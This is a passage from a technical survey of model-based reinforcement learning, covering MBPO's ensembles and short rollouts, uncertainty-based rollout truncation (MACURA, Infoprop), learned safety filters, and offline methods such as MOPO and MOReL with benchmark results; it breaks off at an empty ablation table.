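Janner and colleagues tested MBPO on the full 1,000-step versions of the standard simulated tasks, with five runs each. On Ant, it did as well after 300,000 real steps as Soft Actor-Critic did after 3 million. MBPO learned Hopper in the equivalent of 14 minutes of real time and the walker task in 40 minutes. On Hopper, Soft Actor-Critic learned only slightly faster when it made as many updates per real step as MBPO without using a model, so the imagined data account for most of MBPO's gain.

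On Hopper, using single-step rollouts throughout training kept much of the benefit of the schedule that raised k to 15. Rollouts of 200 steps were still fairly accurate but produced worse policies, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, rebuilt MBPO with only single-step rollouts and matched the original on six OpenAI Gym benchmark tasks. Zhang, Kuppannagari and Prasanna (2020), in *Maximum Entropy Model Rollouts*, also used single-step rollouts, but chose the starting states to make the imagined data more varied. Their algorithm matched MBPO's final performance with a quarter of the policy updates.

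Janner and colleagues also looked for model exploitation by comparing a trained Hopper policy's returns in the model and in the simulator, which were highly correlated. The models for other tasks were less accurate, but they tended to underestimate returns, whereas exploitation would make them overestimate. One likely reason is that random model errors disrupt a well-tuned gait more often than they help it. The ensemble was in place throughout, so the test doesn't show that short rollouts alone prevent exploitation.

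On some tasks outside Gym, the ensemble and short rollouts were not enough. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil ran the same code on 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, which uses the same physics engine. On six of them, MBPO never improved on a random policy, while Soft Actor-Critic without the model learned. They measured the size of the one-step prediction error as a percentage of the size of the true next observation and reward. This error settled well below 25% on all six Gym tasks but stayed above 25% on all six control suite tasks where MBPO failed. On the hopper tasks it stayed above 100%, so predicting zero for every variable would have been more accurate.

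MBPO trains on such predictions like any others because it has no rule for discarding them. That can't be the whole explanation, since the errors on some of the failed tasks were not much larger than those in Gym. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil also tried remedies for overestimated Q-values and for networks that lose their ability to learn, but none consistently closed the gap.

### Protection from exploitation, or a smoother Q-function?

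*Is Model Ensemble Necessary?* (Zheng, Wang et al., 2023) argues that the ensemble helps mainly by regularising the Q-function. The argument starts from the fact that a prediction error matters only through its effect on a value. If a model misplaces the next state by 0.05 and the value there changes by 10 per unit of distance, the value target is off by up to 0.5. If the value changes by 100 per unit, the target is off by up to 5. A function's Lipschitz constant, L, is the steepest rate at which it changes. A small L for the value function limits value-aware model error, which can be measured as the average squared gap between the values of the true and predicted next states.

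Random predictions can lower L. Suppose the pendulum's value is 10 inside the critical angle, beyond which the cart cannot stop it from falling, and 0 outside. A deterministic model gives value targets that jump from 0 to 10 at that angle. If the predicted angle instead has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 radians, the target is 10 times the probability of landing inside the critical angle. The target is 5 when the predicted mean is at the critical angle and 8.4 when it is 0.1 radians inside, and it never changes by more than 40 per radian.

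Differences between the members add to this blurring. If they raised the total variance from 0.01 to 0.03, as in the earlier one-step example, the steepest slope would fall from 40 to about 23. MBPO does not have to measure disagreement to get this effect. The values are blurred most where the members differ most, and if disagreement tracks error, that is also where predictions are most likely to be wrong.

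A Q-function that is too smooth may be unable to represent the true values. Zheng and colleagues prove an error bound with two terms. One grows with L² and the square of the model's error. The other is the error in fitting the Q-function, which they expect to grow as L shrinks. The proof assumes deterministic dynamics and a fixed distribution of training states. They tested the trade-off by capping L on an inverted pendulum. The fitting error dropped sharply as the cap rose from 100 to 1,000 and then levelled off, while the value-aware error kept rising. The best policies came from caps between 1,000 and 4,000.

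They also ran MBPO on the humanoid eight times with each of four kinds of model: a single network or seven networks, with or without a variance output. Seven networks with a variance output did much better than the others. Their average squared prediction error was similar to that of a single deterministic network, but the Q-function trained on them had a much smaller value-aware error and a smaller upper bound on L. This fits the smoothing explanation but doesn't establish the direction of causation, because a policy that exploits model errors could also drive its Q-function to steep and inaccurate values.

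### One network with a smoothed Q-function

For a more direct test, Zheng and colleagues removed the ensemble and smoothed the Q-function explicitly. They used one deterministic network and two kinds of smoothing:

- Spectral normalisation limits how much each layer of the Q-network can stretch its input, which caps L everywhere.
- Robust regularisation searches within 0.1 of each training state for a change that moves the Q-value as much as possible, and penalises the size of that movement. It smooths the Q-function only near the training states.

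They compared both methods with an ensemble of seven probabilistic networks on five MuJoCo tasks, the same family of simulated robots that MBPO used. Each result averages eight runs, and all imagined rollouts lasted one step.

The table shows the final returns. The column headings in the published table appear to be wrong, because they put the lowest scores under the probabilistic ensemble, which contradicts the paper's description of the results. The version here puts those scores under the single deterministic network and the next column's scores under the ensemble.

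| Task | Single network | Seven networks | Single network, penalty weight 0.1 | Single network, best of three weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 3,236 | 4,385 | 4,515 | 4,515 |
| Half-cheetah | 10,519 | 10,648 | 10,982 | 10,982 |
| Ant | 1,684 | 4,290 | 4,592 | 4,592 |
| Humanoid | 468 | 4,235 | 4,531 | 5,123 |
| Hopper | 2,432 | 3,278 | 3,110 | 3,213 |

With robust regularisation and the penalty weight fixed at 0.1, the single network scored 3% to 7% higher than the ensemble on four tasks and 5% lower on Hopper. On the humanoid, it reached the ensemble's final performance with about 60% as many real steps. Training it on the walker for 200,000 real steps took 45 hours, compared with 60 for the ensemble and 30 for the plain single network.

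Spectral normalisation did much worse on the harder tasks. On the humanoid, its best score was 712, because a cap low enough to control the value-aware error everywhere also prevented the Q-function from representing the task. On Ant, combining it with a single probabilistic network worked much better and beat the ensemble. This supports the claim that predicted noise and explicit smoothing have a similar effect.

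### How far the test goes

The experiment shows that an ensemble isn't necessary on these five tasks. It is weaker evidence about why an ensemble works, because a smoothing penalty may also keep the policy from exploiting model errors. If the model wrongly predicts that the robot will reach a very good state, a flat Q-function limits how much the policy can gain from the mistake. The penalty should therefore help under either explanation.

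One of the paper's comparisons does not fit the simplest version of the smoothing account well. On the walker, when the penalty used uniformly random changes instead of worst-case ones, it did only slightly better than the plain single network. Random noise of a fixed size was therefore far less useful than a perturbation aimed at the Q-function's weak points. The ensemble's noise isn't aimed at those points either, but it does vary from state to state, and that may be what makes it effective.

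The single-step rollouts are a larger limitation because they give errors little chance to compound. The original MBPO used branches of up to 25 steps on Ant and the humanoid. In ME-TRPO, whose rollouts lasted 100 steps or more, a single model failed and extra models kept helping. A smoothed Q-function might not be enough for rollouts that long, and this test can't show whether it is. The penalty weight was also tuned for each task, which favours the smoothed network, and differences of a few per cent may be noise.

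A single network also provides no ensemble disagreement to measure. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that existing ways of estimating uncertainty from an ensemble would have to be redesigned. This doesn't affect MBPO, which never measures disagreement, but an algorithm that uses disagreement to stop rollouts or penalise uncertain predictions would need another source of uncertainty.

No later study seems to have repeated the test, so the later evidence is indirect. Qiao, Lyu and Li (2023), in *Mind the Model, Not the Agent*, suggest a third role for the ensemble, compensating for networks that overfit early data. They ran MBPO with one, three, five and seven members while training the networks ten times more often than usual. Going from one member to seven raised the final return by 54% on the humanoid and 20% on the half-cheetah. On the hopper and the walker, the gains were within the wide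 variation between five runs.

Qiao and colleagues then reset the networks' last two hidden layers every 20,000 real steps, which forces them to relearn from the current data. On the humanoid, one network with resets scored 3,123 and seven without resets scored 3,135. The results were also close on Hopper and the walker, but seven networks did much better on the half-cheetah. This suggests that part of the ensemble's benefit, at least with heavy training, comes from limiting overfitting. Overfitting was probably a smaller problem at the usual training rate, where resetting seven networks lowered the humanoid score from 4,012 to 3,123. Qiao and colleagues did not vary the ensemble's size at that rate. They also describe the noise in imagined data as a form of data augmentation that protects the policy and Q-function from overfitting, which is close to Zheng and colleagues' view.

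More recent work has kept ensembles without explaining them. *Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty* (2024) uses smoother Q-functions to make policies more robust to uncertain dynamics, and repeats the warning that too much smoothing harms performance. In June 2026, Frauenknecht and colleagues still described the probabilistic ensemble as a particularly successful design. *Unifying Value Alignment and Assignment in Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied the number of ensemble members on four tasks. A single model did worse, which the paper attributes to its lower accuracy. Three, five and seven members performed about equally well, so the method uses three to save computation.

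## When should an imagined rollout be cut short?

MBPO uses the same rollout length for every starting state, but disagreement among ensemble members can be used to decide when to stop each rollout. MACURA (Model-Based Actor-Critic with Uncertainty-Aware Rollout Adaption, 2024) ends a rollout at the first step where the members disagree too much. Infoprop (2025) also ends rollouts in which many small uncertainties have added up, and it changes how the ensemble generates each step. One research group at RWTH Aachen University developed both methods and most of the applications that followed, so few of the results come from independent tests.

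### Errors inside a trusted region

MACURA keeps MBPO's branched rollouts and its random choice of member at every step. Frauenknecht and colleagues (2024) motivate the early stops with a bound on how far a rollout's return in the model can exceed its return in the real environment. Suppose that, everywhere in a trusted set of states, the total variation distance between the model's predictions and the true dynamics is at most Δ. For a rollout of T steps that stays inside the set, the bound is

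C = 2r_max Δ (1 + 2γ + 3γ² + … + Tγᵀ⁻¹)

With γ = 0.99 and Δ = 0.05, C is 5.2 r_max over 10 steps, where the largest possible return is 9.6 r_max. Over 20 steps, C is 18.5 r_max, which exceeds the largest possible return of 18.2 r_max, so the bound guarantees nothing. Shrinking the trusted set lowers Δ, but errors still accumulate with every step, so MACURA also caps every rollout at 10 steps.

The bound assumes that the real trajectory would also stay inside the trusted set. The algorithm can't observe that trajectory, so it checks only the imagined one and relies on the two staying close.

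### MACURA's threshold

MACURA measures disagreement as the average geometric Jensen–Shannon divergence over all pairs of ensemble members. If two members predict the same noise variance σ² and their means are a distance g apart, this divergence is g²/(8σ²). In the five-member example, the average was 0.63 when the noise standard deviation σ was 0.1, and 0.16 when σ was 0.2.

The cut-off for this number adapts during training:

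1. MACURA starts 200 or 400 rollouts from recorded states and calculates the divergence of the first prediction in each.
2. It takes the 95th percentile of these values. Because the starting states come from real data, this percentile marks the upper end of normal disagreement in familiar territory.
3. It averages the percentiles from all rounds so far and multiplies the result by a scaling factor ξ, which gives the threshold κ.
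4. It continues each rollout until the divergence reaches κ or the rollout reaches 10 steps, and discards the step that crossed the threshold.

If the percentile was 0.4 in the first round and 0.2 in the second, and ξ = 2, then κ is 0.6. The prediction with a divergence of 0.63 would end its rollout, and the one with 0.16 would not. A rollout can end on its first step and contribute no data. MACURA scales the number of policy updates with the amount of imagined data so that it doesn't train too heavily on a few transitions.

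An earlier algorithm, M2AC (2020), ranks its rollouts by uncertainty and drops a fixed share of them after each step. It therefore keeps the least uncertain ones even early in training, when nearly all the predictions may be poor. M2AC measures the divergence between one randomly chosen member and the rest combined, so the result depends on the draw. In the five-member example, the divergence is 0.27 for the middle member and 1.5 for either outermost member. On a simulated pendulum, Frauenknecht and colleagues found this measure noisy, and it was low around the upright resting position even though the model was wrong there. The pairwise measure was smooth, and where it was low, the model's error was also low.

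### What the threshold achieved

On five MuJoCo tasks with five runs each, MACURA learned substantially faster than MBPO and M2AC. The gains were largest on the humanoid and Ant, and MACURA often finished above the model-free Soft Actor-Critic. On the walker, its rollouts started short and grew longer as the model improved, while MBPO's stayed at one step. By the end, MACURA was making more than 40 policy updates per real step. Raising that rate from 30 to 40 made MBPO and M2AC unstable.

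The main comparison gives MACURA an advantage, because it explored with pink noise, a random disturbance of the actions that persists over several steps, while MBPO and M2AC used no noise. When MBPO also used pink noise, along with its hand-tuned rollout schedule, it matched MACURA on some tasks. MACURA still did best on most tasks when none of the algorithms used noise, so its adaptive rollouts probably account for part of the gain.

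Frauenknecht and colleagues present ξ as the only part of the rollout rule that needs tuning. They set it to 0.3 on the walker and 30 on Hopper, a hundredfold range, so the disagreement on familiar data doesn't by itself determine a good cut-off. On the humanoid, a fairly broad middle range of values worked. Higher values let the policy exploit the model, and lower values also made training unstable. The suspected reason for the instability at low values is that a strict filter leaves a narrow set of imagined states, and the Q-functions overfit to them.

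Other changes also worsened results on the humanoid. Training became unstable with the threshold fixed at 150 or 300. When M2AC's measure replaced the pairwise one, the return climbed to about 7,000 and then collapsed. The plain variance of the members' means worked, but less well than the pairwise divergence. On the half-cheetah, both MACURA and MBPO eventually became unstable when training ran for 1 million real steps instead of 400,000.

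### Taking the disagreement out of the rollout

MACURA only changes when a rollout stops, so disagreement between ensemble members still adds variance to its rollouts, as in TS1. In the random walk, each TS1 step adds a variance of 0.03, of which 0.01 comes from noise and 0.02 from disagreement.

Infoprop treats the members as sensors that all measure the same environment. It first fuses their Gaussians into one, giving more weight to members that predict less noise:

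1/v = (1/B) Σ 1/σᵢ²

m = v × (1/B) Σ μᵢ/σᵢ²

Here v is the fused noise variance and m is the fused mean. The epistemic variance d is the spread of the members' means around m:

d = (1/B) Σ (μᵢ − m)²

In the random walk every member predicts the same noise, so v = 0.01, m is a drift of 1.0, and d = 0.02.

The ensemble members learn from overlapping data, so their errors are related to an unknown degree. The noise also belongs to the environment, so using more members shouldn't reduce it. Frauenknecht and colleagues (2025) therefore use covariance intersection, a fusion rule for sensors with unknown correlations. With equal weights, it leaves the variance at 0.01. The usual formula for fusing five independent sensors would wrongly reduce it to 0.002, because it treats the predictions as independent measurements of a fixed quantity.

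Infoprop then draws a next state x from a randomly chosen member, just as TS1 does, and estimates which real state x corresponds to. The calculation is a Kalman update, the standard way of estimating a signal from a noisy measurement. Its gain K is the share of the total variance that comes from the environment's noise:

K = v/(v + d) = 0.01/0.03 = 1/3

The rollout's next state comes from a Gaussian with mean m + K(x − m) and variance (1 − K)v. If the point starts at 0 and the member's draw is x = 1.3, the mean is 1.0 + 0.3/3 = 1.1 and the variance is 0.0067.

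The variance of the whole step now matches the environment's again. The draws x have a variance of 0.03, so the mean has a variance of K² × 0.03 = 0.0033. Adding the remaining 0.0067 gives 0.01. After ten steps the variance is 0.1, as in the true process.

Drawing the next state by way of x gives the same distribution as drawing it directly from the fused Gaussian, but it also lets us define how much information is lost to the model's errors. The variance (1 − K)v is the uncertainty that remains about the real next state once x is known. If all the members agree, K = 1 and x is the real next state. The more they disagree, the less information x gives about it.

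### When the members' average is wrong

The narrow distribution helps only if it is centred near the true state. If the true drift is 1.2, the real point is near 12 after ten steps, while the rollouts centre on 10. The table adds Infoprop to the earlier comparison of TS1 and TS-infinity.

| Method | Variance after ten steps | Distance of the real point from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infoprop | 0.1 | 6.3 standard deviations |
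| TS1 | 0.3 | 3.7 standard deviations |
| TS-infinity | 2.1 | 1.4 standard deviations |

Infoprop's imagined states would never include the real outcome. Averaged over the five possible drifts, the squared error is 2.1, which is 21 times the variance Infoprop predicts.

Frauenknecht and colleagues therefore assume that the members are unbiased, meaning that their average equals the true average wherever the algorithm uses the model, and that no member underestimates the noise. They support both assumptions with a one-dimensional example in which five networks, each with two hidden neurons, learned to predict a random walk. Over 100 steps, Infoprop's rollouts spread slightly more than the real ones and showed no substantial shift. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because a random walk is much easier to learn than a robot's contact with the ground.

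Stopping rollouts where the ensemble members disagree can't help with an error they all share. If all five predicted a drift of 1.0 when the true drift was 1.2, their disagreement would be zero, K would be 1, and Infoprop would treat every step as perfectly reliable.

### Two limits on lost information

Infoprop converts the remaining variance into an entropy, measured in bits:

H = ½ log₂(2πe(1 − K)v) − log₂ δ

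The resolution δ is the smallest difference in the state that matters. With δ = 0.01, each step of the random walk loses 5.1 bits. If more data reduced the disagreement from 0.02 to 0.0002, the loss per step would fall to 2.5 bits. The sum of the entropies along a rollout is the information the rollout has lost about the corresponding real trajectory.

After each retraining, the algorithm calculates this entropy for every recorded transition, separately for each state variable, and uses the values to set two limits per variable. A rollout ends when any variable exceeds either limit. The first limit is the 99th percentile of these values and applies to the information lost in a single step. Exceeding it suggests that the rollout has reached states unlike those in the recorded data. The second limit is 100 times the 1st percentile and applies to the total loss over the rollout. If the 1st percentile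 is 0.5 bits, the total limit is 50 bits, enough for 100 very precise steps that lose 0.5 bits each or 20 steps that lose 2.5 bits each. Frauenknecht and colleagues used the same percentiles and multiplier on every task.

The single-step test can miss strong disagreement when the members predict little noise, because the remaining variance (1 − K)v = vd/(v + d) can never exceed the predicted noise v. If v = 0.0001 and the members disagree as strongly as before, with d = 0.02, the remaining variance is about 0.0001. In a well-learned state with v = 0.01 and d = 0.0002, it is about 0.0002. The entropy is therefore lower in the first state, even though the members disagree far more there. MACURA's divergence separates the two, at about 62 in the first state and 0.006 in the second. It is unclear how often states like the first occur with trained ensembles.

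### Longer rollouts and an unstable learner

Infoprop-Dyna uses Infoprop rollouts in MBPO's training loop. Frauenknecht and colleagues compared rollouts from Infoprop, MBPO and MACURA on Hopper after 120,000 real steps. With each algorithm's usual settings, MBPO's rollouts lasted 11 steps and spread widely, while MACURA's lasted up to 10 and stayed closer to the real data. Infoprop's lasted up to 100 steps and matched the real distribution. When all three could run for 100 steps, MACURA's rollouts started well but drifted away from the real data over long horizons, so a test on single steps isn't enough. The published plots show only one state variable at a time.

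Over five runs per task on HalfCheetah, Walker, Hopper and Ant, Infoprop-Dyna matched or beat MACURA and clearly beat MBPO. It also outperformed Soft Actor-Critic with a fraction of the real data. Its rollouts were substantially longer than those of the other methods on every task except Ant, where they became shorter during training. The researchers suspect the model overfitted to early data and then generalised poorly.

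On the humanoid, performance became unstable towards the end of training. The imagined data still matched the real data, so the rollouts don't seem to be the cause. The drops in return coincided with spikes in the Q-functions' training loss, and more updates per real step made the instability start earlier. Frauenknecht and colleagues suspect that the Q-functions overfitted and lost their ability to learn.

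They tested this idea on Hopper by varying the single-step limit. Lowering it from the 99th to the 97th percentile gave the cleanest imagined data but unstable returns. Raising it to the 99.99th percentile let in worse data but made learning more stable. With layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the policy and Q-networks, learning was stable even at the strictest setting.

This result fits Zheng and colleagues' argument that the noise in MBPO's ensemble helps because it smooths the Q-function. Infoprop removes part of that noise, so the Q-function may need another form of regularisation. But a stricter limit also narrows the range of imagined states, as the explanation for MACURA's instability suggests, and the Hopper test can't separate the two effects.

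### Racing a unicycle robot

The Mini Wheelbot, a small unicycle robot, learned to race with Infoprop-Dyna from 11 minutes of driving (Subhasish, Hose and Trimpe, 2026, *Learning to Race in Minutes*). It trained in one continuous run without a physics simulator. The robot's sensors give only an estimate of its state, so the ensemble predicts the next estimate from a short history of estimates and motor commands. The ensemble doesn't have to learn the track, because the program calculates the positions of the next 30 track points from the predicted state and a known map.

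A person collected the first minute of data by steering the robot with a joystick through an approximate model predictive controller. The agent completed its first lap after six minutes of real data and several laps in a row after seven to eight. At 11 minutes, its average speed was 0.5 metres per second and its top speed 0.97, compared with 0.15 and 0.33 for the controller. It took fast corners with controlled wheel slip, which is hard to simulate accurately from physical equations. Training ran on a computing cluster and took about as long as the driving.

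The speed comparison is less impressive than it looks because no one had designed a controller for this task before. Subhasish and colleagues also didn't repeat the run with MBPO's or MACURA's rollouts, so the experiment shows that long uncertainty-limited rollouts can work on a physical robot, but not how much the uncertainty limits contributed.

### Safety filters from the same ensembles

A safety filter checks each action an agent proposes and changes any that could lead to a failure, such as a fall. This requires reliable predictions many steps ahead. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) trains a filter in Infoprop rollouts. The filter earns a reward of 1 for each imagined step that is safe and within the single-step limit. A failure or a step beyond that limit ends the rollout with a large penalty, so the filter learns to avoid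 uncertain states as if they were dangerous. Reaching the limit on the total loss also ends the rollout but carries no penalty, because it means only that the rollout has become too long to rely on.

The agent then acts in the real environment through the filter and collects new data. These data enlarge the region where the ensemble is reliable, so the next filter can allow more actions. The method, Dyna-SAuR, needs a definition of failure and an initial dataset.

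Eisele and colleagues tested the filter with ten runs each on the MuJoCo walker and on a cart-pole that has to reach a goal near its physical limits. It had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than the three methods they compared it with, and no cart-pole run had more than one. Its return was the highest of the safety methods on the cart-pole and about equal to the best of them on the walker. Infoprop-Dyna without a filter earned more on both tasks but failed far more often. On the walker, returns stopped improving, and the reliable region grew less than on the cart-pole. A filter that avoids uncertain states also makes it harder to collect the data that would resolve the uncertainty, and Eisele and colleagues name exploration in high-dimensional problems as a limitation. Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) add that the filter offers no rigorous guarantee, because it learns from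 sampled rollouts.

A second filter, UPSi, plans at every real step instead of training a separate policy (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026, *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*). It searches for the action closest to the agent's own that lets the system stay within its constraints. Its planner uses the fused noise variance v to predict a region of possible states for each future step. Every region must satisfy the constraints and lie where the ensemble is certain enough.

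UPSi measures certainty by the gain K, averaged over the state variables. In the random walk K is 0.33, and with a disagreement of 0.0002 it would be 0.98. K is only 0.005 when members that predict almost no noise contradict each other, so this measure avoids the weakness of the entropy test.

If the members are unbiased and never underestimate the noise, and if the noise is bounded and the dynamics are smooth, the predicted regions provably contain every state the real system can reach. In a cart-pole test, they contained all 100,000 simulated trajectories, although the researchers supplied the noise and smoothness constants and assumed that the model was certain enough. The learning experiments used a simpler calculation that the proof does not cover. On a pendulum, a cart-pole and a simulated drone, with eight runs each, UPSi caused fewer constraint violations than an earlier ensemble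 filter that had no certainty test, and its returns were similar to MBPO's. The gain was larger on the cart-pole and the drone than on the pendulum. The optimisation is slow, so UPSi is not yet ready for physical robots.

### Cutting rollouts after training

Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026), who work outside the Aachen group, provide one of the clearest tests of truncation in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They try to make a policy already trained with MBPO cope with changes in the robot, such as a heavier torso, without further training. At each real step, a planner searches for better actions in the learned model. After each predicted step, the planner shifts the imagined state a small distance in the direction that lowers its estimated value, so the chosen plan has to work even when things go somewhat worse than predicted.

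Both these shifts and the planner's departures from the trained policy move the imagined states away from the training data. Herremans and colleagues therefore use a rule from the offline method MOReL that ends a rollout when the largest distance between any two members' predictions exceeds a threshold. On Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm, the planner was more robust than the original policy with this rule but did worse than that policy without it. Rollouts on this task lasted at most five steps, so keeping them short wasn't enough to prevent the planner from exploiting the model.

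The published test of removing the rule covers only Reacher. The rule also needed careful tuning. The researchers enlarged the shifts until performance in the normal environment collapsed, lowered the threshold to restore it, and repeated the process until robustness stopped improving. This gave thresholds of 0.05 on Reacher and 5.0 on Hopper. On Hopper, longer rollouts made the robot more robust up to a point, but model error grew explosively beyond 70 steps even with the halting rule, so the researchers also capped rollouts at 40 steps.

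## How do offline methods turn model uncertainty into caution?

An online agent that relies on a wrong prediction soon collects data that contradicts it. If a policy exploits the false prediction that the cart's pendulum stays up by itself, the real pendulum falls and the next round of training corrects the model. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed dataset, such as the logs of an older controller, and never tries its policy while learning. The policy can keep training on the same false prediction, so the algorithm has to discourage it from going where the model may be wrong.

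An agent that stays within the data can do little better than the controller that produced them, so it has to go beyond them cautiously. Two methods from 2020 set out the main ways to do this. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the reward of each step where the model is uncertain, while MOReL ends the rollout at such a step and assigns a low reward from then on.

### From model error to a penalised reward

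Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, start from an exact formula for the gap between a policy's return in the model and its return in reality. Imagine an agent that takes its first j steps in the model and all later steps in the real environment. With j = 0 it earns the real return, and as j grows its return approaches the model's. Moving the switch one step later changes only the transition at step j, which changes the return by the average of γʲ⁺¹G(s, a), where

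G(s, a) = (average value of the model's next state) − (average value of the true next state)

The value of a state here is the real return that the policy would earn from it. Adding up these changes over all j gives

J_model(π) − J_real(π) = γ × (expected sum of γᵗG(sₜ, aₜ) over a rollout in the model)

The algorithm can sample the rollout in the model, but it can only bound G, because calculating G requires the true dynamics. If rewards lie between 0 and r_max, values lie between 0 and r_max/(1 − γ), so G can't exceed r_max/(1 − γ) times the total variation distance between the predicted and true next-state distributions. A tighter bound is possible if values change smoothly with the state, but Yu and colleagues prefer the first bound because nobody can check the smoothness in advance.

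They then assume an admissible error estimator, a function u(s, a) that is never smaller than the true distance for any state and action. Replacing G with its bound turns the formula into a penalised reward:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a), with λ = γr_max/(1 − γ)

A policy's return under r̃ in the model, J_pen, is never higher than its real return. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest J_pen, and let ε_u(π) be the expected discounted sum of u over a rollout of any other policy π. Then

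J_real(π̂) ≥ J_pen(π̂) ≥ J_pen(π) = J_model(π) − λε_u(π) ≥ J_real(π) − 2λε_u(π)

The second inequality holds because π̂ is the best policy under the penalty, and the last one applies the gap formula in the other direction. The result is most useful when π is the policy that collected the data. The model should be accurate along that policy's rollouts, so ε_u is small and π̂ can't be much worse than π. π̂ can be much better than π if some better policy also stays where the model is accurate.

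The theoretical λ is far too large for practical use. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, λ is 99, so a distance of 0.01 nearly cancels the largest possible reward. Yu and colleagues therefore tuned λ for each dataset, and most of their settings were 1 or 5.

### What MOPO's penalty measures in practice

Nobody can calculate an admissible estimator for an unknown environment, so MOPO uses a heuristic. It trains seven probabilistic networks, keeps the five that best predict held-out data, and sets u to the largest noise standard deviation that any of the five predicts, with each network's noise combined across state variables into one number. Yu and colleagues wanted an estimate of both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, and they acknowledge that this one has no theoretical guarantee.

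Because the formula ignores the members' means, in principle it measures noise rather than disagreement. It would penalize a robot for walking on gravel even if the model has learned the gravel well from a thousand earlier walks. The formula may still keep a policy away from unfamiliar states, because the training data don't constrain the predicted variance there. The largest of five unconstrained outputs is often high, so the penalty tends to rise regardless of the real noise.

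Later descriptions often omit that MOPO's original formula uses the largest predicted standard deviation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, describes the uncertainty in MOPO-style methods as typically epistemic and estimated from ensemble disagreement. The original formula is still in use, as in *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026).

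The value of λ can change which action the agent prefers. Suppose the model predicts a reward of 1.0 for a familiar action, with u = 0.1, and 2.5 for an unfamiliar one, with u = 2.0. If later rewards are equal, the agent compares 1.0 − 0.1λ with 2.5 − 2.0λ. The two are equal when 1.9λ = 1.5, or λ ≈ 0.79, and the agent prefers the familiar action when λ is larger.

| λ | Familiar action | Unfamiliar action | Agent prefers |
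|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.50 | unfamiliar |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.50 | unfamiliar |
| 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.92 | either |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | familiar |
| 5 | 0.50 | −7.50 | familiar |

If the predicted 2.5 is a model error, λ = 0.5 leads the agent to act on it. If the prediction is right, the agent gives up 1.5 at every such step when λ = 1. The dataset can't show which is true, and λ is usually chosen by testing the finished policy in the real environment, which an offline method is supposed to avoid. Yu and colleagues chose λ and the rollout length by final performance over three runs.

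### MOReL's halting state

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) divides state–action pairs into known and unknown ones. A pair counts as known if the total variation distance between the model's next-state distribution and the true one is guaranteed to be at most α. Rollouts follow the model at known pairs, but an unknown pair sends the rollout to an artificial state called HALT, which it never leaves and where every step earns a reward of −κ.

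In practice, Kidambi and colleagues train four networks with different starting weights and data orders, and treat a state-action pair as unknown if any two networks' mean predictions are farther apart than a threshold. Unlike MOPO's penalty, this test measures disagreement between the networks.

Halting penalizes unfamiliar actions much more harshly than MOPO does. With κ = 1 and γ = 0.99, entering the HALT state reduces the discounted return by 0.99/(1 − 0.99) = 99. If the unfamiliar action in the example exceeds the threshold, its value is 2.5 − 99 = −96.5. MOPO with λ = 1 subtracts a single penalty of 2.0 for the same action, and the agent can then return to familiar states. Yu and colleagues see this as a possible advantage of the soft penalty.

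If rewards lie between −R and R and κ = R, Kidambi and colleagues prove that the return with halting can exceed the real return only by an amount that shrinks with α. It can fall short of the real return by that amount plus 2R/(1 − γ) × E[γᵀ], where T is the step at which the policy would first enter an unknown pair in the real environment. With γ = 0.99, this extra term is 181R for a policy that leaves the known region at step 10, 73R at step 100 and 1.3R at step 500. Halting can therefore greatly underestimate a good policy only if the policy soon leaves the data. They also prove that, for some environments, no offline algorithm can do much better.

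*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also sends uncertain rollouts to an absorbing state, but with a reward of 0 instead of a negative reward. This is cautious only where continuing would earn more than 0. In a task with negative rewards, such as a penalty for every second of delay, a reward of 0 would make uncertain states attractive.

### Benchmark results

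Yu and colleagues tested MOPO on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, using four datasets for each of the half-cheetah, hopper and walker robots. The random dataset comes from an untrained policy and the medium dataset from a partly trained one. The mixed dataset contains everything an agent recorded during part of its training, and the medium-expert dataset combines good and mediocre behaviour. A random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

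MOPO scored higher than unmodified MBPO on 11 of the 12 datasets and averaged 36.7 to MBPO's 23.5. It beat all the model-free methods on the three mixed datasets. It scored highest on only one of the three medium-expert datasets, although Yu and colleagues describe it as the strongest method on most of them. On the hopper's medium-expert data, it scored 23.7, compared with 56.0 for MBPO and 111.9 for imitating the recorded actions. It also did poorly on the hopper's and walker's medium data, where a narrow range of actions may have left the model unable to generalise.

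Two other tasks changed the goal after the data were collected. The half-cheetah data came from an agent learning to run, and the new task also rewarded jumping. The Ant data came from an agent learning to walk forwards, and the new task rewarded walking at an angle of 30 degrees. MOPO's return was 4,017 on the jumping task, compared with 1,809 for the best recorded episode, and 2,531 on the angled walk, compared with 2,312. It still did fairly well at 45 degrees but failed at 60 and 90.

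MOReL averaged 64.4 on the 12 D4RL datasets, well above MOPO. It scored higher on all eight hopper and walker datasets, while MOPO scored higher on all four half-cheetah ones. The comparison does not isolate the effect of halting, because MOReL also used a different policy learner and a planning horizon of 400 or 500 steps, compared with MOPO's rollouts of one or five. In a separate test without the halting rule, MOReL's returns first matched those of earlier model-free methods but often collapsed after a few hundred policy updates. With halting, they rose almost steadily.

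### What the ablation found

Yu and colleagues replaced or removed parts of MOPO on two D4RL datasets and on the two tasks with changed goals. The disagreement penalty is the largest distance between any ensemble member's mean and the average of the members' means. The true-error penalty uses the model's actual error, which the simulator could supply for only two of the tasks. The table shows average returns.

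| Version | Half-cheetah, mixed | Walker, mixed | Half-cheetah, jumping | Ant, 30 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
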